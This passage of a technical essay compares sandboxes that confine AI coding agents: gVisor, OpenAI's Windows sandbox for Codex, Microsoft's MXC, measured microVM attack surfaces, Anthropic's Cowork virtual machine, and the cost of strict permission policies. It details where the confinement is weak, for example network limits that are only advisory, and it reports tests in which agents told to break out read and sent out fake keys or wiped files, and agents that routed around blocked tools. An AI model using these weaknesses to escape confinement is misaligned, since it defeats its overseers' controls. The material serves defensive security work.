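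gVisor doesn't protect against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from effects such as the processor's timing. The program's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, so the defence has to come from the hardware and the host's kernel. The host also has to limit how much memory and processor time the sandbox can use. Nor can gVisor help if a flaw in the container software starts a container without it, or if a service that the sandbox can reach over the network is itself vulnerable.

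### The configuration decides

gVisor enforces permissions that somebody else has chosen. Docker, Kubernetes or an administrator specifies which host folders to mount and whether the sandbox has a network. If a confined program reads a host file outside those folders, gVisor's developers treat this as a vulnerability. If it reads a secret in a mounted folder, they call this "intended behavior". By the same reasoning, they consider it the administrator's mistake if the sandbox exposes Docker's socket.

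For the repair job, suppose the developer mounts the project folder with write access and leaves the network on. The agent can write its source file (request 1), but any file it writes to a system folder is lost when the container is removed. It can't read the SSH key (request 2) because the key isn't in the sandbox, though it could if the developer mounted the whole home directory. The quick test command `runsc do` also gives the sandbox a read-only view of the host's entire disk.

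Fetching the package (request 3), sending data to an unknown host (request 4) and sending data to a stranger's account (request 5) all succeed. gVisor can switch the network off, which stops all three, but according to its documentation, finer rules belong in the container's network policy. To allow request 3 and block request 4, the developer again needs a proxy and a policy that blocks every other route, and request 5 would still get through.

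Using more sandboxes is one way to get finer permissions. gVisor's developers advise putting different customers' work in different sandboxes, because programs that share one have little protection from each other. A demonstration by gVisor (2026) ran three agents, each in its own sandbox with its own capabilities.

Sakkinen suggests another way, which is to run a simpler sandbox with detailed file rules inside the gVisor container. The Sentry then has to enforce those rules, so the inner sandbox can only use primitives that the Sentry implements. A best-effort Landlock ruleset might lose its rules there, so it is again worth checking at startup that a forbidden read fails.

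### Missing calls and slower files

Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report the largest recent compatibility test in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*. They ran 74,379 coding tasks in ordinary containers and again under gVisor. In ordinary containers, 86.78% passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% passed after the engineers fixed the problems they found. gVisor's slightly higher final pass rate is presumably noise, since some of the tests pass or fail at random.

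The final figure is also slightly optimistic, because the engineers chose their fixes by looking at failures in these same tasks. For a project that nobody has tried under gVisor, the gap could be closer to the original 1.6 percentage points. In the set most like an agent's shell work, all 89 terminal tasks passed in ordinary containers, but two still failed under gVisor after the fixes.

Some of the failures came from missing features, such as a system call for copying part of a file. Others came from small differences in behaviour, one of which made the terminal program tmux keep a processor core 96.6% busy while doing nothing useful. gVisor's slower system calls also made existing timing bugs show up more often. One Android build that had looked like a gVisor failure also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container.

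Differences like these could mislead an agent. A test that fails because of gVisor looks the same as one that fails because of a bug, so the agent may try to fix correct source code. Tan and colleagues recommend running a failed test without gVisor before blaming either the code or the sandbox. An agent that can't leave its sandbox can't run that check, so the developer or an automated test system elsewhere has to.

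Speed is harder to assess. gVisor doesn't slow pure computation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. The overhead comes from system calls, files and the network. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured all three in *The True Cost of Containing*, including the time taken to open files through the Gofer. Directfs and Systrap have since replaced or changed the parts the paper measured, so its results describe an earlier gVisor. In a post for gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group put the time to intercept one system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. That figure also predates Systrap.

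gVisor's own numbers are little help. gVisor's *Performance Guide* still relies mostly on the slow ptrace platform. Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, couldn't match its disk measurements and found gVisor five to six times faster than an ordinary container, which Junior considered suspiciously large. In October 2026, Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, acknowledged that some workloads with heavy file or network use run slower in a standard installation, but they didn't say by how much. Google, Ant Group and the cloud company Modal avoid part of the slowdown with changes to their own Linux kernels.

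The repair job is probably one of the slower tasks, because installing a library and running tests involve many small files. The project folder adds further delay because gVisor treats mounted folders as shared by default and makes extra checks for outside changes, such as edits by the developer. Skipping those checks would be faster, but the agent might then work from an old version of a file.

Most users of an interactive agent may never notice gVisor's slowdown. An agent can spend 90% to 95% of a session waiting for the model, another service or a person, according to Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026). If gVisor doubled the time spent on everything else, the session would take 5% to 10% longer. The slowdown matters more in training, where a company may run thousands of test suites at once and pays for every second of computing.

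### Who uses gVisor, and who controls it

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic puts the code in a gVisor container on its own isolated servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The sandbox protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. The user's machine isn't at risk, because nothing runs there. Claude can't access the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions, so this arrangement doesn't suit an agent that repairs a project on a laptop.

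Tencent starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train models on tasks such as fixing bugs in real repositories. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines. They say microVMs need physical machines, which cost more. Kim and Moritz (2026), in *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*, report starting 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of machines.

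gVisor is much less common on developers' laptops. Perot and Chen mention a macOS version only as a possibility. On Linux, gVisor recently gained a replacement for the `bwrap` command, which could in principle let an agent such as Codex or Claude Code add a second kernel without changing its bubblewrap options. Perot and Chen, who work on gVisor, consider it much more secure than bubblewrap for desktop programs. Their reasoning is sound for flaws in the host's kernel, but gVisor does not protect an SSH key that the bubblewrap options leave readable.

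Google announced on 5 November 2026 that it was donating gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes. The foundation had accepted the project in September at its entry level, called "Sandbox". Ant Group, Modal and the automation company Tines have committed to provide long-term maintainers. A voting system will later give each organisation a say, so that Google can't decide alone.

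The donation may also make gVisor faster. Perot and Chen report that because a single company owned gVisor, Linux's maintainers rejected kernel changes that would speed it up. If the maintainers now accept those changes, all gVisor users will get the improvement that Google and a few others already have. Perot and Chen also say that Google's ownership made other large cloud providers reluctant to sell gVisor as a service.

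Google donated Agent Substrate at the same time. It saves an idle agent's memory and files to storage, gives its place on the machine to another agent, and restores the first agent in under half a second when it has work to do. MacAndrew (2026), in *Google Cloud donates three AI projects to CNCF Sandbox*, quotes a Google executive's claim that it fits ten times as many sandboxes on a machine as standard container software. Because so many agents take turns on the same machines, Google considers a shared kernel an unacceptable risk and pairs Agent Substrate with gVisor or microVMs. The saved copies also need protection because they can include any password or access token the agent had in memory when it stopped.

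## What did OpenAI have to build on Windows?

Windows has neither Linux's isolation primitives nor Seatbelt, and Codex had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published an account of building one, which is useful for other agents too because it explains why the isolation mechanisms already in Windows didn't suit an agent.

OpenAI wanted the same default limits on Windows as on macOS and Linux. Under those limits, a command and every process it starts may read almost anywhere, write only in the project folder, and use the network only with the user's permission. In Wiesen's view, Windows had no ready-made tool comparable to Seatbelt, bubblewrap or seccomp.

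### Three mechanisms that didn't fit

AppContainer is the native Windows sandbox. An app inside it gets only the capabilities its developer requested, which works well when the developer knows exactly what the app needs. But Codex starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the model picks. Wiesen considered AppContainer's isolation strong but meant for much narrower work. Part of the mismatch comes from OpenAI's own requirement that Codex be able to read nearly everything, which is awkward to build on a sandbox that grants access item by item.

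Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop, and everything in it is deleted when the session ends. It runs almost any software and isolates it much more strongly than AppContainer does. But the developer's project, tools and settings are all outside the virtual machine, so OpenAI would have had to set up each desktop and build a way for it to reach the real files. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so many Codex users couldn't have used it.

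Integrity levels looked more promising. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium or high, and a low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file even if the file's permissions allow it. Codex could have run its commands at low integrity and relabelled the project folder as low, without needing administrator rights. But this would have let any other low-integrity process on the laptop change the developer's source code, because a label records a degree of trust rather than a particular program.

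### Two checks for every write

OpenAI instead combined several smaller Windows features. Windows ties permissions to security identifiers (SIDs), and every user, group and login session has one. An access control list (ACL) on a file or folder specifies which SIDs may read, write or run it. Software can create a synthetic SID that belongs to no real user, and OpenAI created one called sandbox-write.

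Each running process has a token that records its identity and privileges. Codex starts the agent's commands with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows apply two checks to every write:

1. The user account that owns the token must have permission.
2. At least one SID on the token's restricted list must also have permission.

Codex gives write access to sandbox-write in the project folder and any other folder the user has made writable. When the agent saves its source file, the write succeeds because the developer's account and sandbox-write both have permission. If a command tries to overwrite the developer's photos, Windows refuses because sandbox-write doesn't have permission, even though the account does. As on Linux, the project's .git folder stays read-only, because Codex denies write access to sandbox-write there and in the .codex and .agents folders.

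The restricted list also includes the login session and the built-in group Everyone. The agent can therefore write to any folder on the disk that Everyone may write to. OpenAI's *Windows* documentation says that Codex may warn about such folders, and advises removing Everyone's write permission where possible.

Landlock and Seatbelt attach their rules to a process, whereas these ACL entries stay on the developer's files. The entries do little harm there, because only the sandbox uses the synthetic SID, but Windows can take a long time to apply them to a large project. They are also slow to change, because a new policy may mean updating permissions throughout a folder tree. On a Mac, Codex can generate a different Seatbelt profile whenever the policy changes.

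### Why the firewall couldn't find the agent

Windows generally requires administrator rights to add firewall rules, and OpenAI wanted this first version to work without them. Codex therefore tried to block the network through environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from the process that started it. The variables sent web and Git traffic to a local address where nothing was listening. Codex also put dummy versions of two SSH tools where the shell would find them before the real ones.

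These measures blocked a lot of ordinary traffic. A package installer would fail, for example, and the user would have to approve the download. But Windows didn't enforce them, so a program that ignored the variables could connect as usual. Some legitimate programs ignore them because they have their own networking code. Wiesen called the protection "advisory" and considered it too risky to rely on.

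Administrator rights alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because a firewall rule had no way to match one command and the processes it started.

| What a rule could match | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| User account | The developer's own programs used the same account |
| Program file | A rule for Codex missed the programs it started, and a rule for Python blocked Python everywhere |
| Port or address | OpenAI wanted to block all outside traffic from the agent's commands, without closing port 443 to other programs |

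Ideally, a firewall rule would have matched the synthetic SID, but Windows Firewall can't match the SIDs on a token's restricted list. So OpenAI decided to run the commands under a different account.

### Accounts for the agent alone

During setup, Codex now creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from the offline account and don't restrict the online account. Codex controls a command's network access by choosing which account runs it. The separate accounts also let Windows distinguish the agent from the developer, even on a laptop that only one person uses.

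Creating the accounts and firewall rules takes administrator rights, so Wiesen calls this version the elevated sandbox and the earlier one the unelevated sandbox. A separate setup program asks for those rights, while Codex itself continues to run as an ordinary program. It starts each command in three steps:

1. Codex, running as the developer, starts a helper program under one of the sandbox accounts.
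2. The helper creates a write-restricted token from its own token.
3. The helper starts the agent's command with the restricted token.

OpenAI added the helper because, on Windows, Codex couldn't reliably start a process under another account with a restricted token. Codex also has to store the sandbox accounts' login details, which it encrypts and keeps where those accounts can't read them.

By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so the new accounts couldn't read the developer's, which normally contains the SSH key. Keeping that restriction would have been more cautious, but OpenAI wanted commands to read whatever the developer could read. The setup program therefore grants the sandbox accounts read access to the profile folder and the main system and program folders. Adding these permissions can take a while, so Codex does it in the background. If a command still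 can't read a folder it needs, the user can grant access to that folder for the session.

Employers often block part of the setup on company laptops, for example by forbidding new local accounts or firewall changes, or by preventing the new accounts from starting programs. When the elevated setup fails, Codex can fall back to the unelevated sandbox, which OpenAI describes as weaker but useful while the IT department fixes the problem. The fallback still limits writes, but an unattended agent would again do better to stop, because the network limits become advisory on the machines where an employer may care most about leaks.

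With the elevated sandbox and the network off, the agent in the repair job can write its source file (request 1). OpenAI meant to let it read files such as the SSH key (request 2), although stricter permissions on the key file may still block it. Fetching the package (request 3), sending data to an unknown host (request 4) and sending data to a stranger's account (request 5) all fail. Under the online account, all three can succeed because the firewall rules don't apply to it. Distinguishing the registry from the unknown host again requires a proxy. In the unelevated sandbox, requests 3 to 5 fail only if the program making them respects the environment variables.

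The attack surface stays large because commands share the host's Windows kernel, and Wiesen describes no equivalent of a seccomp filter to restrict which system calls they can make.

### Microsoft's common policy format

On 2 June 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI published its account, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer lists the files and network destinations that a program may use, and MXC translates the list into settings for an isolation mechanism. The policy stays outside the agent's control. On Linux, MXC uses bubblewrap by default, and on macOS it uses Seatbelt. For Windows, Microsoft described three levels of isolation:

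| Level | How it separates the agent | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Limits one process's access to files and the network within the user's session | Coding agents that need quick responses |
| Session isolation | Runs the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard | Long tasks alongside the user's own work |
| MicroVM | Uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate the agent from the host | Untrusted code or sensitive data |

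The microVM level was only planned at that point. Microsoft wanted it because research showed that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes.

Process isolation comes closest to what OpenAI had been looking for. Microsoft lists a guide to MXC called "Windows AppContainer / BaseContainer guide", so MXC may well use AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected. If so, the difference would be in who writes the permissions and when. MXC's developer kit has a function that finds the tools installed on a machine and adds their folders to the list of readable ones, so the agent's vendor doesn't have to name every compiler in advance.

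Microsoft warned in the project's introduction that some generated policies were "overly permissive" and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, the preview couldn't yet filter connections by host or block access to a particular path, so a policy that allowed reading the home directory couldn't make an exception for the SSH key.

Microsoft declared MXC generally available on 7 October. According to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), the Windows process container needs Windows 11 24H2 or later, and the microVM options were still experimental. MXC also has an audit mode for diagnosing trusted programs. This mode turns off the sandbox's protection, so if a developer left it on while running an agent, MXC would not enforce the agent's policy.

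*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's release post, describes an agent that updates a website. The agent may need to read the production server's settings to understand how the site works, but changing them could take the site down. MXC can let the agent read the settings without letting it change them. OpenAI's two checks make the same distinction, but with MXC, agent vendors don't have to build accounts, tokens and helper programs to enforce it.

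### Codex tries MXC

Codex began to support MXC before its general release. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page listing one developer's changes to Codex, shows that users could select MXC as their Windows sandbox from 17 September. Five days later the developer added an option, off by default, to use MXC where the machine supports it and the configured sandbox elsewhere. OpenAI's own design was therefore still the normal choice. If a user explicitly selects MXC, Codex doesn't switch to another sandbox when a command fails, which is safer than the fallback to the unelevated sandbox.

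With MXC, OpenAI would need much less of its own Windows machinery, but Codex would lose some isolation it already had. Both of OpenAI's sandboxes normally run commands on a private desktop, separate from the developer's windows, which the MXC version doesn't support. MXC also allows network connections in both directions between the sandbox and the rest of the laptop, so Codex can't use it to stop a command from reaching local services. When Codex combines MXC with its proxy, it has to permit those connections and reject any setting that forbids them. The repair agent's tests could then reach a database the developer runs on the same machine, which a careful Seatbelt profile can prevent. The proxy's rules for outside hosts still apply.

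Companies may care more about managing many agents from one place. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft would "soon" let administrators set MXC policies through Intune, its service for managing company devices. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) covered those policies on 20 November. Administrators could use them to set limits that individual developers might not bother to configure.

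MXC doesn't settle request 5. It can limit which hosts a program reaches, CodeReport Global notes, but it can't control what a logged-in account may change on GitHub or a cloud service. Microsoft plans for Entra, its identity service, to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, but Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still described this as a future feature in late November. Entra might eventually help a company trace such an upload to the agent that made it, but tracing wouldn't prevent the upload.

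## How much of the host stays exposed when it is measured?

The usual advice is to run untrusted code in a microVM, because it should expose less of the host than a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested this by measuring five products that run code for AI agents. Their results mostly support the advice, but a product's default settings and the way it is updated can undo much of the benefit of its isolation.

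### What a microVM puts between the agent and the host

A virtual machine imitates a computer closely enough to run an operating system. When an agent's command opens a file inside one, the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, handles the system call, so the host's kernel never receives it.

MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) describe the hardware that makes this fast. Modern Intel and AMD processors have a guest mode, in which the guest kernel can run privileged instructions and manage its own memory. Whenever the guest uses a memory address, the processor translates it a second time, using a table that the guest can't see or change. The guest therefore can't reach memory outside its share.

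A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), also gives the guest an imitated disk and network card, while a hypervisor such as Linux's KVM switches the processor between host and guest. To escape, an attacker would normally need a flaw in the VMM or the hypervisor, which expose much less to attack than a kernel does through its system calls. For example, an imitated disk only reads and writes numbered blocks, whereas a file system also has to handle names, links and renaming.

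A microVM's VMM is small too. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with 1.4 million lines of C in QEMU, a general-purpose VMM. Rust prevents most memory errors, and Firecracker emulates little more than a disk, a network card, a keyboard and a serial port. Firecracker also runs under a seccomp filter, in its own namespaces and under a separate account, in case an attacker takes it over.

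For the repair job, the answers are much the same with a microVM as with gVisor. They depend on which folders the developer shares with the guest and whether a proxy checks the guest's connections.

### Five products on one server

Three of the products use microVMs. Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor as its VMM, e2b uses Firecracker and microsandbox uses libkrun. The other two are gVisor, which runs its own kernel in user space, and Daytona, which runs containers with runc, Docker's default container runtime.

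Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all five with default settings on one server with Linux 6.8. They assessed attack surface, leaks of information about the host, the extra protections a user can add, published vulnerabilities, delays in passing on fixes, and fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input). They chose not to combine the six into an overall ranking because users have different priorities.

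| Product | Kinds of host call, light work | Kinds of host call, heavy work | Calls the filter permits | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 | 8 | Unknown | 12 |
| e2b (Firecracker) | 13 | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 22 | 25 | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | 33 | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| Daytona (runc) | 57 | 62 | No filter | 11 |

The host-call test ran a trivial command a hundred times, then a short Python job that loads two large data libraries, also a hundred times. During these runs, it recorded which kinds of system call each product's own process made to the host's kernel. MicroVMs made the fewest kinds of call and the container made the most, as their designs would suggest.

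The filter column gives the maximum number of different system calls an attacker could make after taking over the process. Firecracker's seccomp filter would restrict them to 55. Cloud Hypervisor has filters on 32 of its 33 threads, but the measurement tool couldn't read the list of permitted calls. The libkrun process has no filter, so an attacker could make any call its account allows.

The last column gives the results of trying to reach 14 kernel features from inside each sandbox. The features, which include BPF, io_uring and user namespaces, all have a history of serious flaws. gVisor did best partly because the Sentry doesn't implement io_uring and some of the others.

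### Why arrakis comes both first and last

arrakis makes the fewest kinds of host call but leaves the most risky features reachable. The two counts come from opposite sides of the boundary. A program in arrakis that reaches io_uring reaches the guest kernel's copy of it. If the program exploits a flaw there, it controls the guest and still has to get past the VMM or the hypervisor. In Daytona, the same request goes to the host's own kernel. The scores of 12 and 11 look alike but describe very different dangers, so the last column is a poor basis for comparing a microVM with a container.

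Andronchik and Lokhmakov rank all five products on this measure and attribute e2b's low score to Firecracker's filter. That explanation is doubtful because, as they say elsewhere in the paper, a guest's system calls stay inside the guest kernel and never reach Firecracker's filter. The way e2b built and configured its guest kernel is a more likely reason.

One of arrakis's 12 features concerns the host more directly. Programs in the guest can use the guest's interface for creating virtual machines, and the host's hypervisor has to do extra work to support a virtual machine inside another. The researchers confirmed with three harmless queries that the interface was live, and said they would tell arrakis's developers before publication.

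A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. Reaching it only means that the kernel passed the request to the code responsible, and the installed version of that code may have no unfixed flaws. The count also gives every feature equal weight.

The host-call counts are also limited because they include only the calls a Python job happened to use, and an attacker would look for others. Calls also differ greatly in how much host code they can reach. For instance, ioctl is a single call that leads to many specialised functions, including those that control KVM, so eight kinds of call could still expose a good deal of the host.

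### Older measurements in nearly the opposite order

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, ran four workloads for ten minutes each and recorded which of the Linux kernel's 806,318 lines the host executed. Ordinary processes with no isolation used 63,163 lines, Firecracker 77,392, containers 90,595 and gVisor 91,161. By this measure, the host ran more kernel code with Firecracker or gVisor, which each add a second kernel, than with no sandbox.

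*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) counted the host kernel functions that each platform called, giving more weight to those that attackers were more likely to exploit. Firecracker called the host kernel most often. gVisor also scored fairly high, and ordinary containers scored low.

Both studies measured how much host code runs during normal work, not how much an attacker can reach, so neither shows that containers are safer. A virtual machine needs the host's hypervisor even when everything inside is well behaved. A benchmark in a container may use little of the kernel, but an attacker in the same container can choose from more than 300 system calls. Under Manadhata and Wing's definition of an attack surface, the limits set by the filters are more informative than these measurements. The 2021 researchers also acknowledged that their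 score misses layered defences, such as the restrictions on the VMM itself.

The older work is still a useful warning that a sandbox with its own kernel also relies on the host's. Anjali and colleagues reported that Firecracker's filter permitted 36 system calls and gVisor's 53, or 68 when gVisor used the host's networking. By 2026 the filters had grown by about half, to 55 calls for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor. Directfs, which lets the Sentry open host files, probably accounts for part of gVisor's increase.

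### What the defaults give away

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for leaked details that identify the host. e2b and microsandbox leaked none, arrakis one (the processor's model name) and gVisor two (the host's total memory and its hardware product name). Daytona leaked ten, including the kernel version and the serial numbers of the disks. For a developer whose agent can already read the home directory, that access is a bigger concern than a leaked disk serial number. The kernel version matters more than the serial numbers, because an attacker can use it to work out which known flaws to try.

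The Daytona results are best read as measurements of a container with most of its protections off, because Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode. This mode switches off Docker's default seccomp filter and AppArmor profile, and a user can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. An ordinary Docker container keeps the default filter, although that filter still permits 361 system calls unconditionally, more than four times as many as gVisor's filter does.

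They may also be out of date. According to Prasakis, Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026, so outsiders can no longer check whether it still uses privileged mode.

### Vulnerabilities on record, and fixes that don't arrive

The researchers also counted the vulnerabilities published between May 2024 and May 2026 in the component each product uses for isolation, and checked whether the products had taken up the fixes.

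| Component and product | Published vulnerabilities | Actual or potential escapes | Public fuzzing | Version the product installs by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor (arrakis) | 2 | 1 | Tests exist but only get compiled | Unchanged for 471 days |
| Firecracker (e2b) | 2 | 2 | None | Unchanged for 399 days |
| libkrun (microsandbox) | 0 | 0 | None | Updated every one to three months |
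| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous | Current |
| runc (Daytona) | 4 | 4 | Two narrow tests | Current |

These vulnerability counts are too small to support a ranking, and they depend on how hard people have looked. libkrun is the clearest example. It has no published vulnerabilities, but its developers document no fuzzing, and the researchers found no academic study of its security. The researchers rightly left libkrun out of their ranking on this measure.

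The kinds of flaws found are more informative than their number. All four in runc could let a program affect the host, because a container has no second kernel to limit the damage. None of gVisor's three were escapes. According to MIT's notes, one advantage of virtual machines is that researchers discover escapes from them less than once a year. That rate no longer seems safe to assume, because in 2026 the developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor published three escapes in about four months, if we include flaws for which nobody has shown a complete attack.

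These eleven vulnerabilities are few compared with the roughly 3,500 published for the Linux kernel in the same two years. Most kernel flaws probably don't help a confined program, but a container is exposed to every flaw that an ordinary process can trigger. Such a flaw usually endangers only the guest in a microVM, and a program under gVisor generally can't reach it.

Fuzzing gives some idea of how many flaws remain. A public service fuzzes gVisor continuously. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its developers only check that they compile. One of these programs covers the disk code in which an outside auditor found the potential escape, so running it might have uncovered the flaw earlier.

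The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's developers fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before announcing them. Users who kept up with releases were therefore already protected, but anyone on an old version had no warning for months.

The long delays occurred downstream. arrakis's developers chose a version of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and had not changed it by late May 2026, 471 days later. They missed 12 releases, including fixes for two serious flaws. The 471 days overstate the exposure to known flaws, since one fix was about 90 days old and the other a week old. Still, nobody seems to have been responsible for updates. By the researchers' count, e2b's default Firecracker version for self-hosting was 399 days old and had lacked the fix for one of Firecracker's potential escapes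 for at least 44 days. They could not determine which version e2b's cloud service used.

In May 2026, arrakis users had strong isolation with two published flaws, while Daytona users had weak isolation with every recent runc fix installed. When choosing a microVM product, how it gets updated therefore matters as much as how well it isolates. The arrakis problem is easy to fix because the version is set on a single line of an installation script.

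### How far to trust the numbers

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume one organisation running hostile code on its own server. They exclude attacks between customers, side channels, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. These assumptions fit an agent on one person's computer reasonably well, but a company that rents out sandboxes would need evidence on all three exclusions.

Some of the results come from reading source code. For example, the researchers observed which protections were active but mostly inferred whether a user could add others, and they warn that some of these additions may stop a product from working. The paper is also inconsistent in places, describing the 2026 flaws as Firecracker's first published escapes but elsewhere listing a potential one from before 2021.

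The researchers list their affiliations as fellows.tech and orbitalab.dev but include no statement of interests, so readers can't tell whether either has a stake in any of the five products. They published their test code and the exact version they used, so others can repeat the measurements. They also corrected their own earlier finding, which had been unfair to Daytona.

For anyone running Claude Code or Codex, the study's biggest gap is that it omits Landlock, Seatbelt and bubblewrap, the mechanisms these agents use.

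TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, covers part of this gap. The company set up a project with fake access keys and a folder of fake secrets outside it, told agents to break out, and compared four sandboxes:

- Claude Code's own sandbox, using Seatbelt, stopped writes outside the project, but the agent could read the keys and send them to an outside host.
- Nono, which uses Landlock or Seatbelt, couldn't protect a single file inside a permitted folder on Linux, and needed careful configuration to limit the network.
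- OMAC, TNG's own wrapper for Seatbelt and Landlock, blocked access to the keys and refused reads and writes outside the project.
- TNG's container protected the host and the keys, but the agent had administrator rights inside and wiped the container's files.

TNG switched off the approval prompts in every product. That probably explains the first result, because Claude Code normally asks the user before a command contacts a new host. The Nono result fits Landlock's design, in which a single layer can't make an exception inside a permitted folder. TNG developed two of the four sandboxes, including the one that did best, and published only a summary. The test covered only the policies and didn't measure how much of the host's kernel an agent could attack under Landlock or Seatbelt.

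Wang and Zheng don't measure this for Sandlock either, since they trust the host's kernel, and nobody else seems to have published comparable figures. A rough estimate is still possible for Linux. Under Landlock or bubblewrap, as in a container, the exposure depends mainly on the seccomp filter the vendor adds. Running the 14 checks inside Claude Code and Codex would be an easy way to find out more. Even a rough estimate is difficult for Seatbelt, because macOS has a different kernel and the system services outside the sandbox add to the attack surface.

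### What a separate kernel costs

Starting a microVM takes longer than applying rules to a process. Wang and Zheng report startup times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. The difference matters if every command gets a new sandbox. If an agent keeps one microVM for a whole session, the 100-millisecond delay happens only once, and no user would notice it.

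The practical drawbacks are larger, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Most Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't rely on their approval. It put Cowork in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, using the virtualisation software that comes with macOS and Windows. The only host files the guest can access are those in the folder the user selects and in Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store, and the guest receives a token that expires when the session ends.

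At first, Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. This improved security because no program outside had the authority to grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs sandboxed, and a misled model or a tired user can cause it to make the wrong choice. But Cowork's original design also meant that whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find out why.

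Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop, which talks to the model, out to the host and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. It says the effect on security was minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections that code can use. That is fair for commands, but the loop also handles text from web pages and documents, and a flaw in its software would now be on the host, outside the virtual machine.

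Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are add-on programs that give the agent abilities such as querying a database. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and broke when it changed, and some couldn't reach programs they needed on the host. They now run like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine therefore isolates less of Cowork than in the original design.

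Companies objected that their security tools can't inspect the virtual machine. Many install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers, which monitors running programs for signs of an attack, but all of Cowork's activity in the virtual machine appears to it as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

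Under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, the agent's commands are ordinary processes on the host, and the company's monitoring software can watch each one. With a virtual machine, the company could install monitoring inside the guest instead, but an attacker who controlled the guest's kernel could switch it off. For a firm that has to detect attacks as they happen, this loss of visibility may be a better reason to hesitate over virtual machines than their speed.

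## Can permissions be set before anyone knows what the agent will do?

Unlike a phone app, an agent can't declare the permissions it needs before it starts, because the model writes the commands as it goes. Even detailed instructions don't determine which permissions it will need. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill, a text describing how to do a kind of job, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context. The same uncertainty made AppContainer a poor match for Codex on Windows.

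In the repair job, installing the missing library requires permissions that the test run shouldn't keep. A developer can set a coarse boundary and let the agent ask for exceptions, can change the policy while the agent works, or can have a language model judge what the task requires.

### What a fixed boundary costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fixed policy hinders an agent. It tested 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems, under three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights in its container and unlimited network access. The middle one removed only the administrator rights. The strict one also made the disk read-only outside a few working folders and limited network access to 205 domains plus the agent's vendor.

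Every agent did worse under the strict policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

Most of that drop came from removing administrator rights, which brought the rate down to 66.9%. The rest of the strict policy, including its limits on files and the network, lowered it by another 1.8 points. An agent on a laptop normally runs without administrator rights anyway, so the 1.8 points are a better guide to how much a sandbox would reduce the rate for its user.

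The network list omitted 21 of the 30 domains used by the benchmark's own solutions, but these omissions alone made only one task impossible. An equivalent file was usually available from a permitted host.

The detours were expensive, though. In 100 runs of one agent under each of two policies on two of the tasks, the strict policy roughly tripled the median cost. The agent nearly always rebuilt a blocked tool from source code or looked for substitute data. Agents seldom gave up early, making an average of 10.5 blocked attempts in runs that hit the network limit.

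These results come from one benchmark, with three runs per task in the main comparison, and they measure only how much the policy hindered the agent. The strict policy still let the agent read the whole disk, so it would have allowed request 2, reading the SSH key.

### Codex's boundary and its exceptions

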